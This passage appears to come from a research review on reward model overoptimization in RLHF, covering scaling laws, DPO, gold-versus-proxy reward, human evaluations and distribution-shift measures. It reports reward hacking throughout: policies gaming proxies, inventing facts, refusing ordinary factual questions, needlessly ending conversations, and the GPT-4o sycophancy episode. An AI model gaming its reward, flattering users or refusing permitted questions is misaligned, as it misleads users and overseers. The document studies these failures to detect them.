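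Both forecasts started from gold scores for lightly optimized policies. A lab without a gold model would need human judgments of the same responses, and small errors in those judgments would change the forecast a lot. Suppose the true best-of-N curve has α = 1 and β = 0.25, so it peaks at 4 nats. The lab measures gold reward at 0.25 nats and 1 nat, where the true gains are 0.44 and 0.75 standard deviations. Each measurement is off by 0.02, roughly the standard error of an average over 2,500 responses. The fitted curve peaks at 2.2 nats if the first measurement is too high and the second too low, and at 12 nats if the errors are reversed. Measuring closer to the peak would reduce this uncertainty, but less of the curve would then remain to be forecast.

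The lab could instead take the coefficients from earlier experiments. In Gao and colleagues' results, the coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, and for reinforcement learning a single value of α worked for all sizes. The lab could therefore use measurements on small proxies to predict the curve for a larger one trained on similar data. The earlier experiments would still need gold scores.

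The proxy's own score, which any lab can measure, was less useful. Gao and colleagues couldn't find a formula that predicted it satisfactorily. It seemed to grow roughly in proportion to √KL at high KL, and it kept rising after gold reward had peaked.

They attribute most of the decline in gold reward to responses outside the proxy's training distribution. As explained earlier, independent normal noise in the proxy would not make gold reward fall. Their explanation supports forecasting failure from the distance between policy outputs and the proxy's training data. But they tracked average scores at each KL, which doesn't establish how much of the decline came from unfamiliar responses.

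### How the peak grows with more comparisons

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of M, the number of comparisons. Four years later, Aouad and colleagues tested their theory's prediction, described earlier, that the best achievable gain grows like √log M. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations and sampled 600 responses to each from a 4-billion-parameter reference policy. Pairing these gave 300 comparisons per prompt and 300,000 in total. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then applied best-of-N to 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 responses each, a KL divergence of about 8 nats. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward at any N they tried.

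The researchers fitted a + b√log M to these peak gains, with a and b free. They repeated this with noisy labels, where random draws reversed about a third of the gold model's preferences, and with the exponential tilt described earlier, applied to the sampled responses. R², the share of variation that the formula explains, was between 0.947 and 0.992 across all ten combinations of proxy size, noise and method.

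A high R² is fairly easy to get here because each fit has two free constants and only ten points, which generally rise. Other slowly growing formulas fit almost as well. For the 0.6B proxy with clean labels and best-of-N, R² was 0.992 for √log M and 0.990 for log M. Statistical tests didn't distinguish the two formulas for this proxy in any condition, and with noisy labels log M fitted slightly better. The tests favored √log M for the two larger proxies with clean labels, but not for the 1.7B proxy with noisy labels and tilting.

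For planning, these two formulas differ little. If both pass through the same gains at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, a tenfold increase to 3 million adds 30% of the improvement between those two points under √log M and 37% under log M. Growth in proportion to √M, which the experiment clearly rules out, would add about 230%. The results are therefore good evidence that each extra comparison helps less than the one before, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

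The researchers increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covers only two prompts. Part of the gain from more data may therefore come from covering more topics, and the experiment can't separate this from the effect of more comparisons on the same topics. The fits also describe how high gold reward gets, not the KL at which it peaks, so they don't test Aouad and colleagues' advice to set the KL budget close to log(pM), where p describes how much prompts overlap.

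The experiments use tilting to simulate reinforcement learning and don't train a policy. A tilted policy can only produce the 8,192 sampled responses, and its KL divergence from the reference policy, measured on those responses, can't exceed about 9 nats. A trained policy can diverge much further from the reference policy and produce responses that the reference policy almost never would.

### Training without a separate reward model

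Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on preference data. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO). It starts from the exponential formula given earlier for the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β. Solving that formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + a constant for each prompt.

The constant cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt. Putting this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss therefore gives a loss that depends only on the policy's probabilities, and the policy acts as its own reward model.

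Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether these algorithms avoid overoptimization. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven penalty strengths for each. In place of the gold model, they used GPT-4 to compare the summaries with human-written ones.

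Win rates rose and then fell as KL increased, much as gold reward had in the earlier experiments. Runs with weak penalties were often best after a quarter of one pass through the data. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL, but a quadratic curve in √KL, the shape of the best-of-N formula, fitted about as well. These results can't establish which of the two formulas is correct, and the formulas can put the peak at very different KL values when the measurements stop short of it.

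An example from the paper shows how such training can shift probability toward unlabeled responses. A prompt has three possible responses, all equally likely at first. One person prefers y₁ to y₂, another prefers y₂ to y₁, and nobody has judged y₃. A policy that gives y₁ and y₂ a probability of 50% each minimizes the loss, but so does one that gives them 0.1% each and y₃ the remaining 99.8%. The loss depends only on the ratio of the probabilities of y₁ and y₂, so the data can't prevent the policy from concentrating on y₃.

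### When gold reward levels off

Newer experiments don't always find a decline. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained a small Qwen policy and a small Llama policy against proxies from the same two families. Both proxies ranked 79.8% of held-out comparisons correctly. The gold reward was the average of two 8-billion-parameter reward models. Each run lasted 600 steps with a KL penalty.

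Proxy reward rose steadily, but gold reward stopped improving and ended training at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. By then, between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold reward. In one run, this share grew from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600, while gold reward peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat.

An alarm for the widening gap between proxy and gold reward should have gone off in these runs, even though there was almost no overoptimization to detect. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the KL penalty, which limits how far the policy can move. In an exploratory run with a much weaker penalty, gold reward fell by 0.067 standard deviations, compared with at most 0.007 in runs with stronger penalties. Gao and colleagues mostly trained without a penalty, which may explain why they saw clearer declines.

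Although the two proxies were equally accurate on the labeled distribution, they led to opposite failures. Wang and colleagues asked the policies about studies, laws, towns and other things that don't exist. Policies trained against the Qwen proxy invented details in 97% to 100% of cases. Policies trained against the Llama proxy did so in 17% to 30% of cases, but they stopped answering many ordinary factual questions. They left 67% of these unanswered when the policy was a Qwen model and 98% when it was a Llama model.

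In other cases, accuracy on labeled data is misleading. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied proxies that read two stories and name the better one. The gold model had 32 billion parameters, and the proxies had between 0.6 and 14 billion. During training, the policy wrote new pairs of stories, the proxy chose between them, and DPO updated the policy on those choices. Some proxies reasoned in writing before giving a verdict, and others answered immediately. The reasoning proxies agreed more often with the gold model on human-written stories, but the proxies that answered immediately produced policies with better peak performance in seven of eight matched comparisons.

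One pair of runs compared a 4-billion-parameter reasoning proxy before and after training, which raised its agreement with the gold model from 60.0% to 83.2%. The policy optimized against the trained proxy reached a gold Elo rating (calculated from wins and losses) of 803, but declined to 501 by step 460, when the policy optimized against the untrained proxy was at 542. If the developer had stopped optimizing the policy at the right time, the more accurate proxy would have been much better.

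A proxy's own score can also mislead developers who are comparing several proxies. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three proxies using best-of-N up to N = 405, a KL divergence of about 5 nats. The standard Bradley-Terry proxy gave its chosen responses the highest normalized scores of the three, but the gold model scored those responses lowest. All three proxies had the same KL divergence at each N, so KL couldn't have distinguished them either.

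### Whether a KL budget transfers

Gao and colleagues found that a KL budget measured with best-of-N doesn't transfer to reinforcement learning, so a lab can't measure one budget and use it for both. Reinforcement learning takes far more KL both to reach the peak gold score and to decline from it. Without a KL penalty, each step modifies the policy left by the previous one, and KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of this growth is unrelated to reward. For example, a policy might start using one synonym more often than another, which increases KL without changing the proxy or gold score.

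Proxy reward was a better common scale for the two methods. Their gold reward curves looked much more alike when plotted against it, although reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold reward. However, adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning raised the proxy reward at a given KL without measurably changing the gold reward. A threshold on proxy reward would therefore transfer fairly well between optimizers but poorly between penalty strengths, while a threshold on KL would transfer only between penalty strengths.

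In those experiments, the penalty acted like early stopping. Gold reward depended on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, and the penalty only made the policy stop moving sooner. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also compares policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, both optimized against a 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. A second comparison with a 3-billion-parameter proxy gave similar results. These results suggest that a lab might be able to find a KL budget on a small policy and use it for a larger one, but they cover only two policy sizes from one model family.

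Model size mattered much more in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments. Under the same penalties, the 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KL than the larger ones and began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to overoptimization. The two findings are compatible because in DPO the policy is its own reward model, so a smaller policy is also a smaller reward model. Gao and colleagues had already found that smaller reward models are easier to overoptimize.

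Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, found a less orderly pattern. They used reinforcement learning to train models of the same three sizes on the same summarization task, but replaced the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's outputs are. With a low learning rate, the 1B and 6.9B models trained stably while their KL grew, but the 2.8B model overoptimized severely at similar KL with every bonus strength they tried. They conclude that the safe amount of KL depends on the model.

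If so, even interpolating between model sizes would be unsafe, since a budget that worked for the smaller and larger models failed for the one in between. However, they ran each configuration only once, used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and acknowledge that chance differences between runs could explain part of the pattern. An entropy bonus also encourages the policy to drift in a way that an ordinary KL penalty doesn't. With a KL penalty, the 2.8B model remained stable at a learning rate ten times higher.

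The location of the proxy's errors can matter more than any of these settings. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) demonstrates this with two proxies that have the same largest error, 0.9, in a small model where every output and its true reward are known. The starting policy has an average true reward of 0.31. The first proxy overrates bad outputs that are rare at first. Flexible optimization against it raises true reward to 0.67 before reducing it to 0.40, while policies restricted to a narrower range of changes end at 0.60. The second proxy overrates an output that is already common. Flexible optimization and best-of-N then lower true reward from the start, and a restricted policy can fall as low as 0.04. Optimizing against the second proxy within a KL budget that suits the first would therefore only lower true reward.

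New labels change the budget as well. Gao and colleagues worked out what their reinforcement learning formula implies if a lab collects fresh comparisons and retrains the proxy during a run. Suppose that k rounds each cover a distance d/k, that these distances add up to d, and that α and β stay the same. Each round then gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), which makes the total

R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

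The slope is zero at the peak, where d = k · exp(α/β − 1), so four rounds would multiply the KL at the peak by 16. Gao and colleagues did not test this, and they expected the formula to fail when there are too many short rounds. Under these assumptions, the relevant distance is how far the policy has moved since its responses were last labeled, and an alarm based on KL from the original reference policy would go off far too early.

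### What a gold model cannot show about people

The gold model defines quality in these experiments, so they measure only how far the proxy departs from the gold model and leave out any difference between the gold model and people. Gao and colleagues describe that difference as a second source of overoptimization that their design can't capture. It includes cases where people are misled, as when a robot hand learned to look as if it were grasping a ball.

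The gold model is also a reward model trained on a limited set of responses. Optimization moves the policy away from the gold model's training data as well as the proxy's, so the gold model's scores are least trustworthy for heavily optimized policies, where the experiment most depends on them. Raychev and colleagues' gold model agreed with Reddit users' votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human-written stories, but they say this doesn't establish that it agrees with people on stories written by an optimized policy. When they repeated part of the work with a different judge model, the results were inconclusive overall.

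Errors that the proxy and the gold model share are especially hard to notice. If both score long answers too highly, the policy will write longer answers and both scores will rise, even if the extra length annoys readers. The experiment would underestimate the damage and put the peak too late. The risk is greatest when both models come from the same family, as in Gao and colleagues' work, where all the reward models used the GPT-3 architecture. They mention correlation between reward models as a reason the results might not carry over to real settings.

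Using several judges gives some protection. Wang and colleagues averaged two gold models built on different base models. The two gold models agreed on 91.4% of a set of test pairs, and judges from two other model families agreed with the gold reward on 85% to 87% of pairs. Both gold models belong to the same published series, so their agreement probably overstates their reliability. The outside judges are a better check, but they are also language models and may share some of the same preferences.

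Human labels are also less consistent than a gold model's. Aouad and colleagues imitated this by reversing labels at random, more often for pairs with similar scores, and the peak gain still grew slowly with more data. Random noise averages out as comparisons accumulate, but the proxy would learn a shared human habit, such as trusting confident answers, as if it were part of quality. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences, and with policies that are actually trained, to future work.

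An example from Gao and colleagues shows how a gold model can miss a failure. The prompt is a riddle that asks what is full of holes but still holds water. Best-of-10 chose "A sponge", the usual answer, which received a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 chose a muddled sentence about a tornado, which scored −0.34. Best-of-30,000 chose a sentence about how potholes let in water and damage vehicles, which scored 0.55. By that score, the extra optimization improved the answer, but most people who know the riddle would probably disagree.

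## Optimization runs judged by people

People can judge a policy's responses directly, which removes the gold model's errors from the measurement. But human judgments are expensive, so human preference curves have fewer points and more noise. The best-known examples date from 2020 and 2022.

### Summaries judged by labelers

Stiennon and colleagues trained summarization policies against an early version of their reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones, and the researchers plotted these preferences on the same scale as the reward model's predictions.

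Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, labelers preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually its predictions were negatively correlated with labelers' choices. The error bars on the plot of these results show one standard error, but the paper does not give the number of comparisons behind each point.

The most heavily optimized policy was 250 nats from the reference policy. Its summary of a post about taking up gymnastics begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Most of its published samples follow the same template, with a run of question marks and a closing plea for help. Any of the distances described earlier would separate these summaries from ordinary ones, but an alarm is useful only if it goes off much earlier, while the summaries still look normal.

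The failure is consistent with the idea that unfamiliar responses cause reward models to fail. The early reward model was trained on about 47,000 comparisons. Only about 2,600 of them included a summary from a policy trained with reinforcement learning, and that policy was just 1.8 nats from its own starting model. The researchers later collected comparisons of summaries from policies at 3.8, 9.4 and 19 nats and trained a new reward model on all the data. The final 1.3-billion-parameter policy, optimized against the new reward model, was 18 nats from its reference policy, and labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time. The new reward model had other improvements too, so the added comparisons may not explain all of its success.

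The researchers also compared PPO with best-of-N. At the same average proxy reward, labelers judged the two methods' summaries similar in quality, although the PPO policies had a larger KL divergence. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that proxy reward is a better common scale than KL for comparing optimizers. OpenAI's post about the same project, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, reports that the best samples had roughly the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of human-written summaries. A lab could therefore track where the policy's scores fall among those of labeled responses without collecting new labels.

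### Conversations judged by crowdworkers

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied chatbots with up to 52 billion parameters. Their KL penalty subtracted only 0.1 reward points at a divergence of 100 nats, and most of their policies stayed below that divergence.

During much of training, proxy reward rose almost linearly with √KL. Bai and colleagues explain this by considering a small change of size δ to the starting policy. KL divergence is at its minimum of zero when δ is zero, so it grows in proportion to δ². Reward generally changes in proportion to δ, because nobody had optimized the starting policy for reward. Reward therefore grows in proportion to √KL while the change is small.

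The lines for policies of different sizes were roughly parallel, so a lab could measure the slope on a small policy and use it to predict a larger policy's proxy reward. But the argument holds for any smooth reward, including one that people would disagree with, so a straight line is no evidence that the reward model still agrees with people's judgments.

To check the scores against human opinion, the researchers saved snapshots of a policy during training and had crowdworkers talk to two at a time, choosing the better response at each turn. The researchers converted these choices into Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning 64% of comparisons. One point of reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

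The snapshots improved significantly during training, but by much less than the reward model predicted. To find the cause, Bai and colleagues applied the reward model to the crowdworkers' own conversations, which removed a large part of the discrepancy. In training, the policy wrote only the final response to conversations that other models had begun, whereas the snapshots wrote every response in the crowdworkers' conversations. A KL divergence measured on the training prompts does not include this shift. The rest of the discrepancy may come from errors in the reward model or from summing preference differences that aren't additive. For example, if A beats B by two points and B beats C by two points, A may beat C by less than four.

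One policy can also be over-optimized for some prompts and under-optimized for others. Earlier in the project, many policies responded to any remotely sensitive question in an exaggerated way, such as by advising users to seek therapy. Bai and colleagues found that such a policy's harmlessness scores were at the upper end of the range in the labeled data, while its helpfulness scores were well within the normal range. A single KL value averaged over all prompts would not have shown this difference.

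A controlled test used two policies trained with the same settings on about 44,000 comparisons each. One set of comparisons came mostly from early models, and the other was an even mix that included best-of-N samples and responses from more recent policies. Crowdworkers preferred the policy trained on the mixed data, which is good evidence that the source of the labeled responses matters as well as their number.

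### A second reward model as a check

Repeated human testing is slow, so Bai and colleagues also tried a check that needs no new labels. They split their comparisons into two halves and trained a reward model on each. They optimized policies against the first model and used the second only to score the results. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the second model's scores were lower than the first's.

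This works because optimization favors responses that the first reward model overrates. The second reward model was trained on different comparisons, so there is no particular reason for it to overrate the same responses. If the two models' errors are independent, the average difference between their scores estimates how much the first overrates the policy's responses.

Errors that both reward models share cancel out when one score is subtracted from the other. Suppose that each score is the sum of gold reward, an error common to both models and an error unique to each, and that these parts are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 1, 0.5 and 0.5. If the first model scores a response 4 points above the mean, the response's gold reward is on average 2 points above the mean, and the shared error and the first model's own error add 1 point each. The second model scores the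 same response 3 points above the mean on average. The average difference between the scores is therefore 1 point, although the first model overrates the response by an average of 2.

Shared errors are likely because both halves of the data come from the same labelers and language models. One of Bai and colleagues' test questions pairs an honest "I don't know" with an answer that pretends to have searched Google and gets the number of US presidential electors wrong. Their reward models strongly preferred the false answer. Stiennon and colleagues found that two reward models of different sizes shared a bias toward longer summaries. When an editor improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the new version 76% of the time, but the reward models preferred it only 64% and 66% of the time. Using an ensemble of reward models doesn't help if they all have the same bias.

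The check has other drawbacks. Each reward model gets half the data, which Stiennon and colleagues estimate lowers accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. The models' scores can also differ in scale. Bai and colleagues subtracted each model's average score on a fixed set of samples, but larger reward models still gave more widely spread scores than smaller ones across policies of different sizes. A gap between reward models of different sizes may therefore appear without any overoptimization.

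Even a genuine gap doesn't mean that gold reward has peaked. In the example with normal errors, gold reward keeps rising as the gap widens. A fall in the held-out score would be stronger evidence of a peak, because it means that the sum of gold reward and the shared error has fallen.

### Later runs

*AlpacaFarm* (2023) describes a way to simulate human feedback with language models, and includes an experiment in which people both labeled the training data and judged the results. As policies reached higher proxy reward, their win rate rose and then fell. With a simple GPT-4 judge in both roles, the win rate no longer fell, and best-of-1024 looked much better than PPO, contrary to the human results. When the simulated judges were made less consistent, the win rate fell again at high proxy reward. Inconsistent labels may therefore make overoptimization worse, though Gao and colleagues found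 overoptimization even with a perfectly consistent gold model. A lab that replaces people with a single AI judge could miss the point where win rate starts to fall.

Recent studies rarely have people judge policies after different amounts of optimization. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends human evaluation only for choosing the final model, because it is too slow and expensive to use during training. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), annotators compared only the trained policy with the base policy. The trained policy won 50.7% of comparisons, lost 8.7% and tied the rest. This is good evidence of improvement, but it can't show whether the policy was even better at an earlier step. Raychev and colleagues tracked policies over time but used a gold model as the judge instead of people. In the declining run described earlier, the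 policy's rating from its own proxy rose from 1,808 to 1,972 as its gold rating fell.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained a reward model to predict when users would leave a "love" reaction on a message, then gave it a weight of 0.1 or 0.3 in training policies that were tested on real users. Users left 9.7% more love reactions at the lower weight and 28% more at the higher one. At the higher weight, however, the policy also began ending conversations unnecessarily, which the paper classed as reward hacking. A curve of love reactions would rise with no peak. Although the reactions came from people, they were a poor check for over-optimization because the policy was being optimized to increase them.

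OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), offline evaluations before the release generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because of the positive user feedback. The company completed the rollout on April 25 and began reversing it three days later.

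The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this helped weaken the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's A/B tests also used thumbs ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so they probably shared the new reward's bias toward agreeable answers, much as two reward models trained on the same labelers' choices can share a bias. OpenAI did not publish how far the policy had moved, so we can't tell from this case whether a distance alarm would have caught the problem.

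### The number of comparisons needed to find a peak

Suppose a lab wants to know whether people prefer a new checkpoint to an old one. If they have no preference, the new checkpoint's win rate is 50%. With n independent comparisons, the standard error of the measured win rate is about 0.5/√n. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of p, the lab needs

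n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]².

| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 194 |
| 55% | 783 |
| 52% | about 4,900 |
| 51% | about 19,600 |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests using at least 500 prompts and treating a win rate above 55% as a meaningful improvement. With 500 comparisons, a policy whose true win rate is 55% has only about a 61% chance of producing a significant result.

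Comparing the checkpoints directly with each other takes far fewer comparisons than comparing each with a fixed set of responses. If one checkpoint beats the fixed responses 55% of the time and the other 50%, the lab needs about 3,130 comparisons to tell them apart, or 1,565 for each checkpoint. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first would also beat the second 55% of the time, so 783 direct comparisons would be enough.

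Disagreement between labelers increases the number of comparisons needed because it pulls measured win rates toward 50%. In Stiennon and colleagues' training data, two labelers agreed 72% of the time. On pairs of summaries from the optimized 6.7-billion-parameter policy, they agreed 60% of the time, with a standard error of 6 points. Suppose perfectly consistent labelers would prefer the new checkpoint on 60% of prompts, and real labelers make mistakes equally often on every pair. At 72% agreement, the measured win rate would be 56.6%, and the lab would need about 440 comparisons instead of 194. At 60% agreement, it would need over 900.

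The peak is harder to find because the curve is almost flat there. Suppose that a policy's win rate against its starting point is a quadratic function of √KL, with a peak of 60% at 16 nats. At 4 and 36 nats, the win rate is 57.5%, and comparing either policy directly with the best one would take about 3,000 judgments. At 9 and 25 nats, the win rate is 59.4%, and the same comparison would take about 47,000 judgments, as many as Stiennon and colleagues used to train their early reward model. Halving the distance from the peak, measured in √KL, multiplies the number of judgments needed by about 16.

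Fitting a curve is more efficient if the lab knows the curve's shape. With 1,000 comparisons against the starting policy at each of 4, 16 and 36 nats, a quadratic fit would give a 95% confidence interval of about 10 to 23 nats for the peak. The lab would have to keep optimizing well past the peak, and the interval would be misleading if the true curve had a different shape.

This imprecision matters more for testing a forecast than for choosing a policy. In this example, researchers with 3,000 human judgments could reject an alarm at 2 nats, but they couldn't tell whether 12 or 20 nats predicted the peak more accurately.

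## Measured accuracy under distribution shift

Finding where gold reward peaks takes many human judgments, but a model's accuracy on a new distribution can be measured with one set of labeled examples. Researchers therefore have much more data on how accuracy changes with the distance between distributions. Most of it comes from older language-processing tasks, in which the new distribution was a different kind of text rather than the output of a policy trained against the model.

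### Regressions of accuracy on distance

Elsahar and Gallé (2019), in *To Annotate or Not?*, tried to predict, without labels from a new domain, how much accuracy a model would lose there. For sentiment classification, they collected reviews from 23 domains: 21 Amazon product categories, Yelp and IMDB. They trained on each domain and tested on the other 22, which gave 506 shifts. For part-of-speech tagging, they had eight domains and 56 shifts.

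Their method requires labels from a few other domains. For each trained model, they measured the distance to each of these domains and the drop in accuracy there, then fitted a straight line to the results. To predict the drop in a new domain, they measured its distance and read the value off the line. The baseline always predicted the average drop.

The proxy A-distance was calculated twice, once with a classifier given the text and once with a classifier given the output of the task model's last layer. Another measure was the drop in the task model's average confidence, calculated before and after calibrating the model on source data. For a third measure, reverse classification accuracy, the task model labels the target texts and a new model trains on those labels. The measure is how much worse the new model does than the original on source data.

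The table gives the average error of the predicted loss, in percentage points.

| Measure | Sentiment | Part of speech | Sentiment with added tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5.20 | 1.06 | 4.35 |
| Proxy A-distance, text | 2.51 | 1.24 | 4.35 |
| Proxy A-distance, last layer | 2.15 | 0.89 | 4.60 |
| Confidence | 2.85 | 0.89 | 2.88 |
| Calibrated confidence | 2.67 | 1.12 | 2.81 |
| Reverse classification accuracy | 2.88 | 1.08 | 3.63 |

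For sentiment, the last-layer distance cut the average error by more than half and the largest error from 12.8 points to 4.6. For part-of-speech tagging, three of the five measures did worse than the baseline, although the paper's text says all five improved on it. The baseline was off by only about one point, so there was little error left to reduce.

The last column comes from a test designed to make the distance measures fail. Elsahar and Gallé added one tag to every source review and a different tag to every target review. The tags have no bearing on sentiment, but they let a classifier separate any two domains perfectly. The text-based distance was then at its maximum for every shift, so it couldn't predict which shifts were worse. The last-layer distance failed too, except in deeper models, which had partly learned to ignore the tags. Confidence could still predict which shifts were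 worse. A policy that opens every answer with the same new greeting could make a text-based alarm useless in the same way.

The relationship between distance and lost accuracy also differed between models trained on different sources, so a line fitted for one reward model may not suit another. *Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift* (2023) points out that such regressions need several labeled evaluation domains. In RLHF, these would be earlier checkpoints or runs whose responses people had judged. Elsahar and Gallé got acceptable errors with only three labeled domains, but a new product category is often no more distant than the categories already labeled. A policy under training keeps moving further from the labeled data, so the lab would have to extrapolate.

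*Domain Divergences* (Ramesh Kashyap, Hazarika et al., 2020) compared 12 divergence measures on about 130 shifts in three tasks. It reported correlations between the measures and the loss of accuracy, rather than errors in predicting that loss.

| Measure | Part of speech | Named entities | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy A-distance | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence of word frequencies | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
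| Rényi divergence of word frequencies | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| Kernel distance (MMD, rational quadratic kernel) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Cosine distance | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.01 |

The best measure differed for each task and explained only 23%, 25% and 51% of the variation in lost accuracy (the squared correlations). Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues' description of the proxy A-distance as a reliable indicator seems generous for correlations near 0.5. They calculated one correlation per task across all source models, so some of the scatter may come from differences between models. The sentiment figures come from only five domains, or 20 shifts.

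More recent work has moved from classifiers to generated text. *DA-Pred* (Afzal, Matthes and Fabbri, 2025) predicted how the quality of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's summaries changes between 14 datasets. A regression on word-based features, such as shared vocabulary, explained 41% of the variance. Adding features such as similarity of meaning and an AI judge's scores on the source summaries raised this to 92%, but the root-mean-square error fell only from 0.23 to 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1. The two regressions appear to predict different quality scores, and much of the rise in explained variance probably comes from the second score varying more.

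### Reward models on unfamiliar text

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023), LeVine, Pikus and colleagues tested an open reward model on the summarization comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues collected. They translated the posts, the summaries or both from English into French, Spanish and German, and assumed that translation would not change people's preferences.

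They also measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The reward model's confidence in a choice is the Bradley-Terry probability of the response it prefers. To get the calibration error, they grouped choices by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

| Prompt | Responses | Ranking accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
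| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

A classifier can tell French from English almost perfectly, so translating either the prompts or the responses would push a text-based proxy A-distance close to its maximum. Yet translating the prompts lowered accuracy by 2 points, and translating the responses lowered it by 6.6. A developer could not have known from the distance alone which loss to expect, or that both would be moderate.

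LeVine and colleagues varied the size of the shift by inserting, deleting or replacing words at random. Accuracy fell as they changed more words, again mostly because of changes to the responses. Even completely random prompts reduced accuracy less than the researchers expected. If a reward model's accuracy hardly depends on the post, its scores probably don't reflect whether the summary is faithful to the post, and a policy could exploit this.

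When the responses shifted only slightly, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. Confidence dropped enough to match accuracy only when the responses were heavily scrambled. An alarm based on falling confidence would therefore react too weakly to small shifts, when a warning is most useful. Elsahar and Gallé's regression could correct for this if the relationship between confidence and accuracy were stable, because it learns what accuracy to expect from a given fall in confidence. LeVine and colleagues warn that random edits may not represent any real shift and that the original preference may no longer hold after heavy scrambling.

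They also tried to detect shifted pairs from the reward model's scores alone. For responses with scores r₁ and r₂, they calculated an energy score,

energy = −log(exp r₁ + exp r₂),

and treated high energy as a sign of unfamiliar text. A pair with translated responses had higher energy than an English pair about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With only the prompt translated, the figure was 63%.

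This detector is badly suited to RLHF. Optimization raises the policy's scores, which lowers the energy, so the responses would seem more familiar the further the policy moved. The energy also depends on the arbitrary constant that Bradley-Terry training leaves in each prompt's scores.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, measured accuracy on responses that came from optimization itself. Their reward model has a second output that learns to predict the next token in the reward model's own training data. They call a response unsupported if it contains any token that has zero probability under this output. (Language models give every token some probability, so in practice "zero" has to mean below a cutoff.)

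One study paired each response that a policy produced during RLHF with the initial policy's response to the same prompt, and used a gold model as the judge. The proxy reward model ranked 75.9% of pairs correctly when the responses were supported, about the same as on its test set, but only 58.1% when they were unsupported. The share of unsupported responses grew as training continued.

If accuracy within each group stayed constant, a lab could forecast overall accuracy from the share of unsupported responses. Overall accuracy would be 72.3% when a fifth of responses were unsupported and 65.2% when three-fifths were. But the accuracies for the two groups are averages over a whole run, and unsupported responses are more common late in training. Supported responses from late checkpoints may also be harder to rank than those from earlier checkpoints.

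The 58.1% accuracy is also less alarming than it looks. Late in a run, the proxy should score almost every optimized response above the initial one. Its accuracy on these pairs is then how often the gold model also scores the optimized response higher, which is the policy's gold win rate against its starting point. An accuracy of 58% would mean that the unsupported responses were still better than the initial ones more often than not.

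### Disagreement discrepancy

These studies needed labeled target data to measure accuracy. In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) try to bound accuracy without target labels. They search for a second model, called a critic, that agrees with the model in use on source data but disagrees with it on target data. If no simple critic can do this, they conclude that the model's target error is probably low.

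Let ε_S(h, h′) be how often models h and h′ disagree on source inputs, and ε_T(h, h′) how often they disagree on target inputs. The disagreement discrepancy is

Δ(h, h′) = ε_T(h, h′) − ε_S(h, h′).

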